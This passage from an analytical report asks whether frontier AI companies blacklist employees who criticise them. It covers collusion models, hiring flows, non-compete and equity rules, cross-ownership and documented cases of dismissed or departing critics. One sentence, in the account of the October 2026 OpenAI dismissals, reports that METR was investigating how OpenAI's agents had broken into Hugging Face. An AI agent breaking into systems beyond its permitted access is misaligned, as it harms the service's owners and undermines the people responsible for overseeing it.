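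More importantly for the question of blacklisting, the figures combine different kinds of harm. Career harm can mean losing a job and finding another at lower pay, or being turned away by every employer in the industry. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, a law article, treats the later refusals as a separate harm and argues for separate redress. Beri and Baker's summary doesn't separate these harms, so we can't tell from it how many of the 13 to 17 people whose careers suffered were turned away by other employers, or why.

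Some people who seem blacklisted may have stopped applying. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported drug companies, which found that half had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. An engineer in that condition might take a year off or move to a quieter field even though no employer had refused her.

Figures on later earnings would help, but they are scarce. Beri and Baker found only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing of any kind. According to Reuben and Stephenson, a 2010 study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees who exposed fraud had such poor career prospects that it was surprising anyone did it.

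Even good earnings data would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the whistleblowers would have earned if they had kept quiet. Reuben and Stephenson point out that if less productive employees are more likely to report wrongdoing, comparing whistleblowers with average employees exaggerates the damage. Such a comparison could also understate the damage. About 80 per cent of the 30 insiders in Beri and Baker's sample were mid-level employees or executives, and most were well educated. People like that probably find new work more easily than a junior colleague would, and they may have earned enough before to lose a lot and still have a good salary.

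Serious career damage is common among known whistleblowers, though far from universal. There is much less evidence that rival employers caused it, and almost none that they acted together.

### What would break a shared refusal

Scarce skills are the most direct threat to a blacklist. If hiring Lindqvist would bring an employer $50 million, the blacklist will hold only if each employer gains at least $5.6 million a year from the others' refusal to hire her, even if they are certain to notice a breach. A value of $50 million is not absurd for the best-paid AI researchers. For a junior policy analyst who is worth only $50,000 more than the next applicant, a gain of less than $6,000 a year could be enough to sustain the blacklist.

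A critic would also have a better chance of finding work in a boom than after a round of layoffs. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that price collusion is hardest to sustain when demand peaks, because cheating brings more than usual and the punishment comes later, when there is less to lose. Similarly, a company rushing to finish a new model needs good engineers immediately, but can wait for whatever it gains from frightening its own staff.

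Rapid innovation also weakens collusion, because a company that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals needs their cooperation less and has less to fear from their retaliation. If a company expects to benefit from the blacklist for only two more years and d is 0.9, the future benefit is worth 1.71 times B instead of nine times, so B has to be at least $2.9 million to keep out the $5 million engineer. Some leaders of AI companies talk as if the race will be over within a few years. If they believe it, they should be unreliable partners in a blacklist whose benefits come slowly.

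A company might also gain from being seen to hire her, because a respected critic could help it attract other researchers who care about safety and make its promises more believable to customers and governments. If hiring Lindqvist also persuaded two colleagues to join, each worth $3 million to the company, G would rise from $5 million to $11 million and the necessary B from $0.56 million to $1.2 million. The gain would be largest for a company that competes on its reputation for safety, provided it expects to live up to that reputation while she works there.

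This benefit goes mainly to the first company that hires her. A second company that hires another critic a year later gets less attention. The companies may therefore compete to hire a few famous dissenters and ignore the rest.

A single willing employer can break a blacklist, but the critic is still worse off than before. Lindqvist can go back to training large models, but she can't use a second offer to negotiate her pay, and she has nowhere else to go if she falls out with her new manager. If she then discovers that this company is skipping safety tests too, she will have more to lose by speaking up than she did the first time.

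## How freely do researchers move between frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI companies hired many of each other's researchers in 2025 and 2026, often at very high pay, which would be hard to explain if they had a general no-poach agreement. This evidence is less useful for judging whether they would all turn away a particular critic. That depends partly on how many employers there are and how closely they are connected.

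### How many employers are there?

The number of frontier AI companies depends on who is counting and for what purpose. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses hiring data, lists six "frontier AI labs": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. It left out Meta only because LinkedIn doesn't separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at 10 companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

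Other organisations also want people with these skills, though few of them could offer Nora Lindqvist, the invented engineer, the work she does now.

| Kind of employer | Examples | Could she go on training very large models? |
|---|---|---|
| Main American companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Yes |
| Other established developers | Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere | Yes, though not always the most capable ones |
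| Start-ups founded by leading researchers | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection AI, Discovery Loop | Only if investors pay for enough computing power |
| Chinese companies | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance | Yes, but she would probably have to move |
| Universities | Stanford, Oxford | Rarely, because they can't afford the computing power |
| Government institutes | Britain's AI Security Institute | No, but she could test other people's models |
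| Non-profit evaluators | METR | No, but she could test other people's models |

Start-ups are the fastest-growing group of alternative employers. In August 2026 four senior Google researchers, including its chief scientist Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. It is hard to blacklist researchers this famous, because they can start their own companies. Lindqvist could not raise that much money, but she could apply for a job at a start-up that had.

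Institutes and non-profits that test models are obvious next employers for an engineer who complained about skipped safety tests, but they pay much less. They also usually need the AI companies' cooperation to examine a model before its release, so they might hesitate to hire someone those companies dislike.

A better guide than any list is where people actually go. Zeki found that 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Economists convert shares like these into an equivalent number of equal-sized employers:

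equivalent number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If four employers each hire a quarter of the leavers, the equivalent number of employers is 1 / (4 × 0.25²), or 4. For DeepMind's leavers, the squares of the three known shares add up to about 0.126. The equivalent number is about 8 if the other 40 per cent scattered among employers that each hired very few of them, because such small shares add almost nothing to the sum. It is about 5.6 if they went to as few employers as possible, with none taking more than OpenAI did.

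DeepMind's researchers therefore had the equivalent of about six to eight possible employers, compared with Lindqvist's four. Suppose again that each employer has a 90 per cent chance of turning down a known critic. The chance that all of them refuse falls from 66 per cent with four employers to 48 per cent with seven, but the critic would still find no job almost half the time.

### Who moves where

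In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to a summary on the technology site OODA Loop. He was trying to staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were.

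Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers because, he said, it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. He decided this unilaterally and accepted the risk that people would leave. Apple and Pixar had the same worry about their pay scales in the 2000s, but they agreed not to cold-call each other's staff.

Researchers have also moved in other directions. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. The paper on AlphaFold's second version has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind.

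Andrej Karpathy's move to Anthropic in May 2026 attracted a lot of attention, but it is weaker evidence of competition because Anthropic did not have to hire him away from a rival. Karpathy helped found OpenAI but had left in 2024 and was working independently, according to The State of AI's *The AI Talent War Has No Handcuffs Left* (2026).

Zeki's figures cover far more people. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

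These ratios make fast-growing companies look better at retaining staff than they are. If two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, they have the same departure rate. But if the first hires 200 people that year and the second hires 1,100, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 11 to 1.

Growth doesn't fully explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year and OpenAI's by 97 per cent. If 2025 was a typical year, those rates and ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21.

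An earlier dataset, from SignalFire's 2025 report, shows a similar pattern. According to Fortune (2025), the report found that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent. SignalFire's 2026 report says that engineers at a dozen large technology companies leave at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a company would keep about 83 per cent of its new engineers for two years (0.91²) and lose 17 per cent. Anthropic and DeepMind lost a little more than that share, and OpenAI lost nearly twice as much. All three probably lost people faster than this comparison suggests, because some of the employees SignalFire counted had started only a few months before.

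Movement between companies was also one-sided. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. This is encouraging for critics of OpenAI or DeepMind, since a large rival readily hires their colleagues. It is much less useful to a critic of Anthropic, because so few people leave Anthropic that there is little evidence about how its rivals treat those who do.

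Both firms sell to the industry they describe. Both also rely on what people post about their jobs, so Zeki's count may miss some people. It also excludes managers and all non-technical staff, so it doesn't cover the policy analysts and junior employees who are easiest to replace. Neither dataset includes people who applied to another company and never got a reply.

### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

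The strictest reported limits on moving between companies are at Google DeepMind in Britain. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, some staff had to wait months before joining a rival, and some senior researchers faced a year of paid "garden leave", during which they could not take another job. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, publicly urged researchers not to sign such contracts.

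British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than an employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Garden leave differs because the person is still employed and serves out a notice period at home. They receive their salary, so they are much better off than someone who is blacklisted, but they lose touch with a field that can change a lot in a year.

An employer can also waive either restriction, so it could let a well-liked researcher start at a rival next month and make a troublesome one wait the full year. Google said in 2025 that it used non-competes "selectively". There is no evidence that it chose people for their opinions, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had.

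The rules may soon change. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) asked for views on reforms ranging from a time limit to a complete ban, according to the legal site Mondaq. One option would ban the clauses below a certain salary and limit them to three months above it. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, supports a compromise of this kind. A DeepMind researcher would almost certainly earn more than the threshold, so might still have to wait three months.

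On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses. Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, noted the same day that Burnham had given no details of how the law would work. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reported that the autumn Budget added little detail.

A ban on non-competes might not achieve much if it left garden leave alone. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicted that firms would use more garden leave instead. Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, asking for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, a Ukrainian news report, writes that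 the minister for AI has promised to look at long notice periods.

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, and most major American AI companies have their headquarters or large offices there. Two state laws that took effect in 2024 extended the ban to agreements signed in other states and required employers to tell staff that any existing non-competes were void.

There is no equivalent national rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to ban most non-competes in April 2024, but federal judges blocked the ban that August, a few weeks before it was due to take effect. On 5 September 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. It now challenges individual employers instead, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). The lack of a national ban makes almost no difference to an engineer in San Francisco, but it matters to a colleague in a state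 that allows non-competes.

California's ban protects Lindqvist's right to leave her job. It does not oblige anyone else to hire her.

### Stock, secrets and visas

AI companies pay much of a researcher's compensation in stock that the researcher earns gradually, usually over about four years. Suppose Lindqvist's employer grants her stock worth $4 million on these terms and she leaves after 18 months. She keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. Rival companies often replace the lost stock for sought-after people, but a critic with only one offer can't insist on this, and one with no offer loses the money.

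*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees will receive a special class of voting shares, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor. These shares carry votes on only a few matters and no right to money, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Losing them would therefore give employees little reason to stay.

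Trade-secret law can deter companies from hiring a rival's employees, as well as deterring the employees from moving. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. Companies have the right to sue over theft, but a whistleblower may also have copied documents to prove what went wrong, and a rival's lawyers might prefer to avoid hiring that person even if no court would hold the copying against them.

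A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor the visa, change to a different status or leave the country. If Lindqvist were in this position, a few slow replies from rival employers would be enough to use up that time.

### Deals that move whole teams

Some large companies have hired a start-up's leaders and many of its researchers while paying to license its technology, which leaves the start-up nominally independent. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, and Google did it with Character.AI that August.

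Such a deal can make the people it covers very rich, and they can still leave later. Noam Shazeer returned to Google through the Character.AI deal and left for OpenAI less than two years later. But each deal removes a serious independent employer from the market. The buyer also chooses whom to take, so it could leave out someone with a reputation for causing trouble without formally rejecting an application.

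### Who owns part of whom

In the 2000s the companies' closest links were directors who sat on several boards. The best-documented links among AI companies today are investments.

Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing power and owns part of it. Google was expected to hold 13.7 per cent of Anthropic after Anthropic's public offering in November, and Amazon 14.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Neither stake carries ordinary votes, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power on most matters. But Google has other sources of influence. According to Rijo, it can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

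Microsoft received about 27 per cent of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though later investment may have reduced its share. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It had given up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024.

In theory, an investor with stakes in competing companies would like them to bid less for staff. If Anthropic pays $10 million more than it needs to for a Google researcher, Google bears about $1.4 million of that cost through its 13.7 per cent stake in Anthropic. Google also has to pay more to keep its remaining researchers. It would reduce both costs if Anthropic stopped approaching its researchers.

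Anthropic hired a quarter of the researchers who left DeepMind, more than any other company. This is the best evidence against a general no-hire agreement between the two companies, because Google seems to have had both a motive and the means to get one. But it is poor evidence about individuals, since the total would look the same if a Google executive had asked Anthropic not to hire one particular engineer, as Steve Jobs asked Google not to hire the four engineers in Paris.

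### Is there a no-hire term in any AI deal?

No public document or news report has shown that a partnership between frontier AI companies includes a no-hire term. This is limited evidence that none exists, because the companies keep much of the text of their agreements secret. Anthropic published its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom in October 2026, but blacked out large parts of them. US securities rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and that isn't important to investors. The omissions Rijo describes are mostly commercial figures, such as chip prices and revenue targets, but a promise not to recruit a partner's engineers could perhaps have been omitted under the same rules.

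No-hire clauses are common in business contracts. Consulting firms, for example, often make clients promise not to hire the consultants they send. A clause between a cloud company and an AI company that covered only the engineers on their joint project would affect few people and might well be lawful.

A secret no-poach agreement would probably not appear in a contract. Intel and Google had only a handshake agreement, and the contracts between the Silicon Valley companies probably didn't mention most of their no-poach agreements.

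### Sharing information about threats

The Frontier Model Forum gives the companies a regular channel for sharing confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers.

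Information about copying can identify individuals. Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China* reported that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and that it traced some of the accounts to senior staff. If Anthropic passed on their names, OpenAI would have good reason to be careful about hiring them.

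There is no public evidence that frontier AI companies exchange personnel files or the results of security vetting. Tech Brew says the companies wanted to be sure that sharing information about copying would not lead to an antitrust case, and subscribers have since sued several of them over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Sharing a list of engineers not to hire would presumably worry company lawyers far more than sharing data on fake accounts.

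Government vetting could work like a blacklist even if the companies shared no information. An engineer who loses a US security clearance can't do classified work for any contractor. As AI companies do more classified work, one government decision could bar a critic from part of the job market, though most jobs at these companies still need no clearance.

### If AI systems do more of the research

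AI systems already do much of the routine work of building new models, and the companies want them to do more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Karpathy joined Anthropic to build a team that will use Claude to speed up research on training its successors.

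This could make most researchers easier to exclude. In the earlier model of a blacklist, the benefit each company needs to keep refusing Lindqvist is proportional to what it would gain by hiring her. If AI agents could do nine tenths of what sets her apart, each company would need only a tenth as much benefit to keep refusing her.

Someone unusually good at directing AI agents could instead become more valuable, because each good decision would affect much more work. SignalFire's 2026 report finds signs of both effects in the wider technology industry. It says AI tools make experienced engineers much more productive, while hiring of new graduates has fallen since 2019 by about 65 per cent at large technology companies and 76 per cent at young start-ups. AI does not explain the whole fall, since many companies overhired in 2021 and 2022 and experienced workers now compete for fewer openings.

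Frontier AI companies don't yet seem to need fewer people. OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly doubled their research and engineering staff every year, if not more, and a company growing that fast can't be very selective. If growth stopped and a few hundred people supervised most of the research, each company could be selective enough to reject anyone who seemed likely to speak out. Fewer insiders would know enough to warn the public, and each would find it harder to stay anonymous.

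## What has happened to AI employees who spoke out?

The evidence on how AI companies treat employees who criticise them publicly comes from individual careers and is easy to misread. A critic who no longer works at a frontier AI company may have lost the job as punishment, been rejected by rivals, or stopped wanting to build these systems. The evidence also leaves out employees who decided to keep quiet.

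The table lists some of the best-documented cases since 2020.

| Person, employer and year | Objection | Employer's account | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Google wanted her to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models | The paper fell short of its standards, and she resigned | Founded a research institute |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | She moved confidential files out of the company | Joined Hugging Face |
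| William Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Companies are racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe | He resigned; OpenAI defended its safety record | Campaigned, then joined Anthropic |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security against foreign spies | He leaked information | Founded an investment firm |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI would not behave responsibly | He resigned; OpenAI defended its safety record | Runs a non-profit, the AI Futures Project |
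| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety came second to new products | He resigned; OpenAI agreed it had more to do | Joined Anthropic |
| Ibtihal Aboussad, Microsoft, 2025 | Sales of AI services to Israel's military | She deliberately disrupted a company event | Not established |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, 2026 | Its Pentagon deal needed more thought about surveillance and autonomous weapons | She resigned; OpenAI said the deal ruled both out | Not established |
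| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are gambling with people's lives | He resigned; a senior colleague agreed about the danger | Said he was leaving the industry |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers | They mishandled sensitive information | Not established |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Rushed launches leave too little room for care | He resigned; OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices | Not established |

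Employers dismissed seven of these people, though Google says that Gebru resigned. The other six left by choice, and two of them, Saunders and Leike, later joined another frontier AI company. Of the seven, only Gebru, Mitchell and Aschenbrenner have a confirmed next job, and none went to a frontier AI company. These numbers are small, and Gebru and Aschenbrenner founded their own organisations, so they may never have applied to a frontier AI company. It is also too early to judge the people who left in September and October 2026, because they may be taking a few months off.

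The table leaves out Suchir Balaji, who resigned from OpenAI in August 2024 and argued that its use of copyrighted material broke US law. He died that November.

### Fired, but for what?

Employers seldom admit to firing someone for criticism, and outsiders often can't check the employer's stated reason. In five of the seven dismissals, the employer said the person had mishandled information.

Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had a dispute with the company over a research paper she had written with colleagues inside and outside Google. The paper described how large language models could deepen bias against minorities, among other harms. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions for staying and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google couldn't meet them. Google said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Jeff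 Dean, who ran its AI research, said the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication. Gebru says Google fired her, and El Touny (2026) also counts it as a dismissal in *Whistleblowing as a Shield*.

Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, reportedly then searched company messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. Three years later, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner after accusing him of a leak. He had called the company's protection against foreign threats "egregiously insufficient". He says the supposed leak was a planning document that he had shown to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said his security warnings were not the reason it fired him.

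In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The company's first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), said that an internal investigation had confirmed the violations. A week later, the three published a four-page letter and gave their own accounts. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) compares those accounts with OpenAI's.

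Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni also worked on the investigation. According to Huo, Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

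Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access.

OpenAI says all three broke its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with what the three had recommended.

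OpenAI may be right. It has to control who sees its secrets, and it could have good reasons not to publish details about former staff. But it hasn't released the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the messages Korbak sent to METR, and METR declined to comment.

The stated reason could make it harder for the three to get hired elsewhere even if OpenAI never contacts a rival, because the accusation was in the news. If OpenAI really put nothing in writing, Korbak has no document to show a recruiter who wants to check his account.

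Wang also wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Such rumours could easily reach recruiters at other companies, though it would be a guess to say they have.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI also had financial leverage over employees who left voluntarily. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the company pressed them to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity.

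Vested equity is stock that an employee has earned by staying long enough. Nora Lindqvist, the hypothetical engineer, would normally lose only her unvested stock when she left. Under OpenAI's terms, she could also have lost her $1.5 million in vested stock.

OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, and for about seven years hardly anyone outside knew. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, everyone signed and then could not talk about it. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. News outlets later put his equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million, and he said it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention.

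Kokotajlo confirmed his refusal in an online comment on 11 May. Six days later Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published an investigation into the agreements, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Sam Altman promised that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about it and signed off on it.

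OpenAI told current and former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. The announcement didn't change the confidentiality agreement that Kokotajlo signed when he joined, which he had noted still bound him. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed the exit agreements, but AIWI counts only five who have said that OpenAI released them. The small count doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI broke its promise, since most people have no reason to announce their release.

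Anthropic had put similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

The same month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, that the agreements illegally prevented employees from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman asking OpenAI to remove any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked, among other things, how many employees had requested permission to contact federal authorities. The SEC has not disclosed any action, according to AIWI. It usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the complaint and dropped it, or never opened a case.

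OpenAI's agreements did not stop former employees from working for a rival. Read literally, a promise not to damage OpenAI's finances could have covered helping a competitor, but California's ban on non-competes would almost certainly have prevented OpenAI from enforcing it that way. The agreements did keep people quiet, though, and rivals had no reason to shun people whose criticism they had never heard. So the years before 2024 provide very little evidence about how rivals treat people who criticise OpenAI.

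### Who signed the 2024 letter

The row over the exit agreements helped bring together thirteen insiders, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, who signed the *Right to Warn* letter of 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous ways of reporting risks, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

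The letter mentioned fear of retaliation, and the signatures are consistent with that fear. Of the thirteen signatories, five still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and four of those five signed anonymously, compared with two of the eight who had left. The four all worked at OpenAI. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still works there and leads a research team, so signing has not visibly hurt him. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance.

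Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found that the warnings lacked detail. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Confidentiality agreements may have kept the signatories from saying more.

The lack of detail may also have protected their careers. Someone who warns in general terms that the industry is reckless has not revealed any company's private information, so a new employer has little reason to fear that they will. Someone who published internal test results might find it much harder to get work.

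At least six of the seven who gave their names have found or kept work. Besides Nanda, they include Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who are both at Anthropic. Ziegler left OpenAI in 2021 and worked at two AI safety non-profits before joining Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton each run a non-profit, and Carroll Wainwright joined an undisclosed organisation in August 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI. Ramana Kumar's current employer is unknown, though he leads an open-source software project. Outsiders cannot track the careers of the six who signed anonymously.

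### Did any rival refuse to hire a critic?

Jan Leike's case shows that a rival may be glad to hire a critic. He co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 he resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." Later that month he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

But Leike was one of the best-known safety researchers in the world, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, partly over similar disagreements. Hiring him brought Anthropic rare skills and embarrassed OpenAI. Saunders, a less prominent engineer, is a better test. In September 2024 he told a Senate hearing that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. He now works at Anthropic, although his criticism covers it too.

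None of the cases here shows OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI hiring a rival's public critic, or any company hiring a public critic of Anthropic. This may mean little, because many more engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic than in the other direction.

El Touny makes the broadest claim of exclusion. She writes that AI whistleblowers became "industry pariahs" and that some couldn't find work immediately after their stories came out. But she doesn't name anyone a company refused to hire, or any company that refused, and a gap between jobs is common after an abrupt departure, whatever caused it. Her list of whistleblowers also includes Saunders, Leike and Nanda, and "pariah" doesn't seem to fit any of them.

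These accounts show that employers have dismissed people who raised concerns, for reasons those people dispute, and that OpenAI threatened to take money its staff had already earned. None of the accounts specifically alleges that one AI company asked another not to hire a critic, or includes a message, list or testimony showing such a request. Nobody in them describes applying to several companies and being rejected by all of them.

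Cross-company blacklisting in AI is unproven, but these accounts would probably look the same if it had happened once or twice. The people affected might never find out, like the engineers Google dropped from its Paris plans.

### Leaving for good

Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and attacked both companies in a post that drew more than 115 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he announced he was leaving the industry when he resigned. No rival had had a chance to refuse him by then, so his departure is not evidence of blacklisting, though someone looking only at his job history could easily mistake it for that.

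Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock there would have vested, so the decision still cost him money. He still owns OpenAI stock, and criticising the company could have put it at risk if its old exit terms had applied to him. Coxon had no wrongdoing to report. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that it would have to cut corners later if it was under pressure to race.

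Robinson also objected to a way of working more than to any single act. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October, he said that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. He argued that OpenAI's fast-paced culture makes failures more likely, as summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He repeated this argument in a radio interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Someone with these views might not want to work at any of OpenAI's rivals, even if they all offered him a job.

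Others had attractive alternatives. Aschenbrenner raised money for a fund that invests in AI. Gebru has argued against building ever larger general-purpose models, so she probably would not want to return to a company that builds them.

Separating choice from exclusion would require knowing where each person applied and how each employer responded. Even then, some people would be hard to classify. If Lindqvist never applies to a rival because she expects it to reject her, she has made a choice, but she made it because she feared exclusion.

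### When a thousand people sign

Many AI employees criticise the industry, or even their own employer, and stay in their jobs. The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

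Collective protests have been much larger. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter urging their own leaders to refuse such uses.

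Signing with a thousand others is safer than speaking alone. Suppose a company wanted to punish ten signatories to deter others. If 20 people had signed, each would face a 50 per cent risk, but if 1,100 had signed, the risk would be below 1 per cent. Signing is also safer when powerful people agree. The pacing letter was addressed to the government, and by September some chief executives were also calling for a slowdown. The signatories of the court brief included Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had defended the company's treatment of Gebru in 2020.

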